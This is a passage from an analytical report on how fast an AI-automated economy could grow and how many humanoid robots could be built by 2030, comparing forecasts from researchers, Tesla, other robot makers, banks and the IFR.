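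Growth at the maximum rate requires people to forgo nearly any rise in their standard of living. If consumption stayed fixed, the share of output reinvested would pass 60% by the second year of Binder's transition and approach 90% by the fourth, compared with about 20% in the United States today.

Binder answers that moderate reinvestment is enough. He calculates that if people consumed half of the output, both the economy and consumption would still double every 20 months. He also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one consumed half its output and the other consumed none, the country that consumed none would be producing about twice as much as the other after two years.

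A reader of the series asked who would buy all the goods, since production today ultimately serves what people want. Consumer demand can support growth for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Beyond that point, the case for further growth depends on governments and companies wanting power or larger projects, which the tables don't cover.

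### Tasks that stay with people

The model assumes from its first day that machines can do every job. Binder gives a simple answer to the objection that some tasks may resist automation. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. In general, if robots do a share f of the work, output can rise by a factor of:

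1 ÷ (1 − f)

This works only if people can switch quickly. If output doubles every year, the number of people doing the remaining task must also double every year, which is hard if the task takes several years to learn or has to be done at a remote mine. The limit would also arrive soon, since a 20-fold increase at that rate takes only a little over four years. Binder expects people to have automated the last tasks by then. Otherwise, growth would slow towards the rate at which people could be trained and hired.

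By the same formula, partial automation would allow much less growth. If robots did half of all work, output could only double. At 80%, it could rise fivefold. The 20-fold increase requires 95% automation, so an estimate of how much an automated economy could grow depends heavily on how much of the last few percent of work robots can do.

### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. He is right about the model. Its tables can't show whether AI will learn to do every job or whether governments would allow it, because Binder assumes both. *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly accepts the point. It describes the usual forecast of slow growth as a forecast that full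 automation won't happen, and says this "may be right".

Binder argues separately that robots are likely to be used to build more robots, because the profits would be enormous. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to hold back, they would still have to persuade every other country.

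The argument is convincing when applied to neighbouring states but weaker when applied to the whole world. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but the most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines, and most rare-earth magnets come from China. A few governments could therefore slow the early stages considerably if they agreed to, though their control would weaken once other countries learned to make such machines and magnets.

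### What robots do in a robot factory

UBTECH describes its Liuzhou plant as a working example of "robots building robots", according to Global Times. The humanoids that move materials there are mainly Cruzr models, which have wheels. UBTECH and the German company Siemens developed the software that schedules the work and tracks each robot's parts.

Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a Turkish newspaper article, reports that humanoids don't assemble other humanoids from start to finish. Special machines, robot arms and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws of various kinds, so assembling one takes a lot of fine work.

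The plant also does only the last step in making a robot. Motors, gearboxes and sensors come from suppliers, and a UBTECH vice-president told Global Times that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult. Those suppliers also employ workers, as do the steelworks and mines that provide their materials.

Neither UBTECH nor its suppliers have published how much of this work robots do. Suppose, for illustration, that final assembly takes a fifth of the labour needed to build a humanoid and that robots do half of it. Robots would then do 10% of the total labour, and by the formula above the same workforce could make 11% more robots. Automation is further along for fixed arms. The Japanese company FANUC has used its own arms to build arms for decades, but world installations of industrial robots still grew by only about 3% a year between 2022 and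 2025, because people do so much of the other work and customers wanted few additional robots.

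## How many robots there could be by 2030

If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The world would then have between 3 and 7.5 million of them, compared with about 7 million industrial robots. Without that advance, output would probably be much lower. Making a billion robots a year by 2030 would require output to grow about twelvefold every year, while output in the fastest-growing wartime industry rose less than fivefold a year.

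### What the forecasts count

Some forecasts give how many robots will be built each year and others give the total in existence, so their figures can't be compared directly. Musk's is the highest. *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he told Forbes in May 2026 to expect at least 100 million humanoids within five years, and perhaps a billion. In September he said it would take ten years to reach a billion. Both forecasts are for the total in existence.

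J.P. Morgan's forecast covers only US production. Shah reports in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* that on 12 November 2026 the bank predicted 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids a year by 2030 and about 1.5 million by 2035. Morgan Stanley's latest shipment forecast is only for China in 2026, where it expects 50,000 humanoids, according to Chen (2026) in *China's robot rush*. The IFR's 2025 outlook covers industrial robots.

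| Forecast | Figure | Output or stock | Robots counted | Assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière, April 2026, from factories and parts | 5–10 million a year plausible at the end of 2030 | Annualised output | Humanoids, worldwide | Robots can do most manual work from the end of 2027 |
| Denain and Rivière, from past demand shocks | 10–30 million a year at the end of 2030 | Annualised output | Humanoids, worldwide | The same |
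| Musk, May 2026 | 100 million to 1 billion by 2031 | Stock | Humanoids, worldwide | AI surpasses any one person by 2027 |
| J.P. Morgan, November 2026 | 300,000–400,000 a year by 2030 | Annual output | Humanoids made in the US | Steady commercial progress |
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | 50,000 in 2026 | Annual shipments | Humanoids, China | Today's technology |
| IFR, September 2025 | More than 700,000 in 2028 | Annual installations | Industrial robots, worldwide | No sudden leap |

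Binder's path to 20 million robots is not in the table because he counts years from the start of full automation, whenever that comes.

### A demand shock at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière suppose that present trends continue until the end of 2027, when robots suddenly become useful for most manual work. They expect factories to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then, which looks reasonable. Counts for the first half of 2026 work out to between 38,000 and 50,000 a year. Output would have to double every nine to ten months to reach 200,000 in time, which is slower growth than most of the recent counts suggest.

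The forecast for the three years after the shock starts with the 1.4- to 2.2-fold acceleration seen in past demand shocks, which would raise annual growth from 2.5-fold to between 3.5- and 5.5-fold.

| Date | Output growing 3.5-fold a year | Output growing 5.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| End of 2028 | 700,000 | 1.1 million |
| End of 2029 | 2.5 million | 6 million |
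| End of 2030 | 9 million | 33 million |

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 to 30 million. Growth compounds over three years, so the result depends heavily on which historical case is the best guide. The acceleration of 1.7 in American tank production would give about 16 million humanoids a year, and the 1.2 for attack drones would give 5.5 million.

They then estimate lower ranges based on what factories and suppliers could deliver. They say that a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "seems clearly achievable". They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if makers of speed reducers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably have to be simple, without highly dexterous hands.

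Most of the gap comes from the time needed to build factories. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 adding capacity, which leaves only about two years of fast growth. If output grew 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year for two years instead of three, it would reach 2.5 to 6 million, within the range Denain and Rivière estimate from factories and parts. The top of the historical range is hard to reach because even a 30-fold increase in the supply of reducers would support only 15 million humanoids a year.

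The lower ranges are more convincing. Past multipliers already include some construction delays, but American carmakers in the 1940s had large factories and experienced suppliers to convert, and humanoid makers have neither. However, demand could be stronger than in any historical case, and the estimates leave out superintelligent management and robots that help build robots.

Their figures for other machines show the same pattern:

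| Annualised output at the end of 2030 | From past demand shocks | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Very difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The estimated range for 2030 is higher for quadrupeds than for humanoids because quadrupeds start from a larger base and need fewer small reducers. Drone makers can expand production before they have large factories, though making a billion drones a year would require far more propellers than the world makes now. Quadrupeds and drones would need arms to replace many manual workers.

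All these ranges assume the shock happens at the end of 2027. If it came a year later, only about one year of fast growth would remain before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière give no probability for a shock at the end of 2027. They have released a series of questions on the future of robotics with the forecasting site Metaculus, where people can enter their own estimates.

### Why the present trend is a weak guide

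If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to 16 million in 2030. That is more than Denain and Rivière think plausible even with a demand shock, which this projection doesn't include. Those 16 million robots would need about 360 million reducers, more than 20 times what the world makes now. Manufacturers would also need new kinds of buyers, because laboratories, classrooms and stages can't absorb millions of robots a year.

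The trend may already be slowing. The research firm Frost & Sullivan estimates that customers bought 35,000 humanoids in 2025 and 36,000 in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. On those figures, the annual rate of sales doubled in roughly nine months, whereas Counterpoint's finding that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year fits a doubling time of six months. Frost & Sullivan includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, which may explain both its higher totals and its slower growth. It counts only 6,000 full-size humanoids with advanced AI in the first half of 2026.

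Morgan Stanley's forecast also implies slower growth than the six-month trend. The bank raised its forecast for China's 2026 humanoid robot shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Chinese firms had already shipped between 18,000 and 24,000 by the end of June, depending on the count. To reach 50,000, they would have to ship roughly 10 to 80% more in the second half of the year than in the first. On the six-month trend, they would ship 100% more.

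### From annual output to stock

An annualised rate of 10 million at the end of 2030 doesn't mean that 10 million robots exist. If output grows at a steady percentage rate for three years, the number made in that time is:

robots made = 3 × (final rate − starting rate) ÷ ln(final rate ÷ starting rate)

If annual output grew at a steady rate from 200,000 to 10 million over three years, manufacturers would make 3 × 9.8 million ÷ 3.91, or about 7.5 million robots. If they spent all of 2028 building factories and output stayed at 200,000 that year, they would make only about 5.2 million. The last column of the table assumes steady growth and that robots start work six months after leaving the factory.

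| Annualised output at the end of 2030 | Made in 2028–2030 with steady growth | Made if growth starts a year late | At work by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | 1.9–3.1 million | 1.5–2.3 million | 1.3–1.9 million |
| 5–10 million | 4.5–7.5 million | 3.2–5.2 million | 2.5–3.8 million |
| 15 million | 10.3 million | 7.1 million | 4.9 million |

Robots from before 2028 would add only about 200,000. Wear would have a limited effect, because most of the stock would be new. If output grew steadily to 10 million a year and every robot lasted exactly one year, 5.6 million would still be in service at the end of 2030, compared with 7.5 million if none had worn out. But a much shorter life would reduce the number in service much more. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Musk said the company still had to make sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use (Lambert 2026,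 *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

At half human speed and 70% uptime, 3.8 million working robots would do the work of about 5.9 million people if they ran around the clock, or about 1.3 million if they ran a single shift. Billions of people do physical work, so even the number of robots at the top of the plausible range would replace well under 1% of them by the end of 2030.

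### Company targets and how often companies meet them

Tesla's targets are by far the largest, and the company has missed most of those whose deadlines have passed. IEEE Spectrum reported plans for 5,000 robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. TweakTown's *Elon Musk on Optimus robots* quotes Musk as aiming for 50,000 to 100,000 in the second year of production and gives his 2027 target as more than 500,000.

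Tesla's output of Optimus robots in 2026 was much lower than planned. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the company was building several hundred a week by September. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, citing The Information, says Tesla had made only dozens a week in the second quarter and wanted a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Even if output rose steadily from 300 a week in early August to 1,000 at the end of December, Tesla would make about 14,000 robots in those months, less than a third of its 2026 target.

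Hands are a large part of the problem. The hand and forearm of the current version contain more than 100 screws and other small parts, and Playtech reports that workers still do much of the assembly manually because the automated equipment doesn't always align the parts correctly. Some touch sensors have also failed.

| Tesla's plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Make 5,000–10,000 robots in 2025 | None doing useful work a year later |
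| Show the third version in early 2026 | Not yet shown in late October |
| Make at least 50,000 robots in 2026 | Several hundred a week by September |
| Start mass production by the end of 2026 | Announced in October 2026 |
| Make about 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Musk says at least a year away, possibly longer |

Tesla announced in October that production had started, meeting the end-of-2026 target that Dolphin Research had reported. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that the company describes the robots from its new Fremont line as its first of production quality. Tesla hasn't published how many it has made. Musk had become more cautious by January, when he warned that output would increase more slowly than expected (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

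iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* calculates that 20,000 robots a week would be just over a million a year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, output would have to grow 40- to 67-fold between August 2026 and the end of 2027, doubling at least once every three months. This is not impossible, because a single new factory can grow faster than a whole industry, but Tesla is still redesigning the hands and doesn't expect to solve its main problems until around the end of 2027.

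Many of the first robots won't go to customers either. Lambert reports that Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks and collect training data, and to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027. At 500 a week, building 10,000 would take 20 weeks. These robots count towards output and the total stock but do no useful work at first.

On its second-quarter call in 2026, Tesla said it was aiming for a much larger line in Texas that could make 10 million robots a year, and that mass production would be extremely difficult, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). That line would match the top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for the whole world. By their floor-space estimate, it would need about 20 times the space of Tesla's existing Texas plant, unless Tesla used space far more efficiently than any humanoid factory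 has. In October, Tesla still listed the line as under construction. Tesla warns that installed capacity differs from the current production rate, and in mid-2026 it gave no capacity figure for either Optimus line.

Other American companies have smaller targets. 1X wants to make 100,000 robots a year by 2027, ten times the capacity it claims for its first factory. Figure sees "a path to 100,000 robots" by 2029, according to IEEE Spectrum. Agility expected to ship hundreds in 2025 but sold none in the first half of 2026.

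Chinese makers have a better record of shipping robots. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about 14,300 in the first half of 2026, more than Tesla is likely to make in the whole year. But Unitree and UBTECH would each have to sell robots several times as fast to meet their latest plans, and many of the robots shipped so far are small or research models.

The sum of these plans would be a poor forecast because its accuracy would depend mostly on whether Tesla meets its targets. Tesla plans to build a million robots a year at Fremont, ten times 1X's target, and 10 million a year in Texas.

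### Bank forecasts and industrial robots

Banks earn money when clients trade shares or raise capital, so they benefit from enthusiasm about a new industry. J.P. Morgan's forecast came with investment advice. Shah reports that the bank sees parts suppliers as the best near-term opportunity and favours several, including the American company Timken and China's Leaderdrive. The bank has more to gain from a growing robot market than an independent research group does, though this doesn't make its forecast wrong.

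J.P. Morgan is still much more cautious than Tesla. It says most American manufacturers other than Tesla are aiming for 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year. If the four others it names each reached that level, they would make 40,000 to 120,000 in total. Tesla would then have to make roughly 180,000 to 360,000, about a fifth to a third of Fremont's planned capacity, for the country to reach the bank's 2030 forecast. If the other four expanded further, Tesla would need to make even fewer.

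Scaling the forecast up to the world requires guessing the American share of output. If the United States made a tenth of all humanoids in 2030, world output would be 3 to 4 million. That is slightly above the range Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, even though they assume a sudden leap in ability and the forecast doesn't. The American share was below 3% in the first half of 2026, but tariffs and Tesla's new line could raise it a lot.

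J.P. Morgan thinks the main limit in the near term is supply, especially of hands, actuators, AI and factory capacity. Demand may be a limit too. Laurente-Ticong's *JPMorgan Forecasts 1.5 Million US Humanoid Robots by 2035* cites a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which only 3% of organisations were expanding humanoids across several operations or sites, and another 9% reported limited use. More capable robots would presumably increase adoption, but the bank's forecast depends on robots improving well before 2030.

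Banks' short-term forecasts have been fairly accurate or too low. Bank of America expected 18,000 humanoid shipments in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum. IDC later counted just over 18,000, and Denain and Rivière counted about 16,000, though Frost & Sullivan's broader count was almost twice as high. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China by nearly 80% halfway through the year. These cases don't show how accurate the banks' forecasts are four years ahead.

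Industrial robots are much easier to predict. IFR's forecast of 575,000 installations in 2025 was 5% below the actual number, and it forecast more than 700,000 for 2028. Installations would have to grow about 5% a year from 2025 to reach 700,000. If that pace continued to 2030, factories would install about 3.5 million robots in five years, while about 1.6 million old ones would leave the count under IFR's twelve-year rule. The stock would rise from 5.1 million to about 7 million.

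Even large changes in the growth of installations would have little effect on that number, because most of the industrial robots that will be in service in 2030 already exist. If installations stayed at the 2025 level, the stock would reach about 6.5 million in 2030. If they grew by 11% every year, as they did in 2025, it would reach about 7.7 million. Almost all of the humanoids that will be in service in 2030, however, have yet to be made.

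### What a billion robots by 2030 would take

Todd suggests that converted car factories could be making a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Musk's higher figure is a billion robots in existence by 2031. The table shows the growth needed to reach a billion by the end of 2030. It uses Morgan Stanley's figure of 50,000 robots for China as a rough estimate of world output in 2026, since China makes nearly all humanoids.

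| Goal | Starting point | Growth in output needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Make 1 billion robots during 2030 | 50,000 made in 2026 | 12-fold |
| Reach a rate of 1 billion a year at the end of 2030 | 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 | 17-fold |
| Have made 1 billion robots by the end of 2030 | 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 | 25-fold |

Reaching a billion robots is the hardest of the three goals because the robots made earlier add so little to the total. Production would have to exceed a rate of 3 billion a year by the end of 2030 to bring the total to a billion.

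American synthetic rubber output grew 4.65-fold a year, the fastest of the historical cases. If humanoid output grew that fast from 50,000 in 2026, it would reach about 23 million in 2030, or 2% of a billion. Kokotajlo guessed that output might grow tenfold a year in an all-out war effort, but even that would give only 500 million in 2030. Making a billion humanoids a year would also require about 22 billion reducers, roughly 1,300 times current world production.

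If about 40,000 humanoids existed in mid-2026, the stock would have to double every four months to reach Musk's figure of a billion in five years, or every eight months to reach it in ten. Even his lower figure of 100 million by 2031 would require doubling about every five months. According to Teslarati, he talked at Tesla's 2025 shareholder meeting of a production line that would make 100 million robots a year and might be on Mars.

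No historical case rules out a billion robots by 2030, because none involved AI that could design factories or robots that could build them. But neither wartime production nor the present trend supports a forecast of a billion. Such a forecast depends on this kind of AI arriving very soon and shortening the time it takes to build factories, machine tools and supply chains. Robot makers have yet to show that AI can shorten that time.
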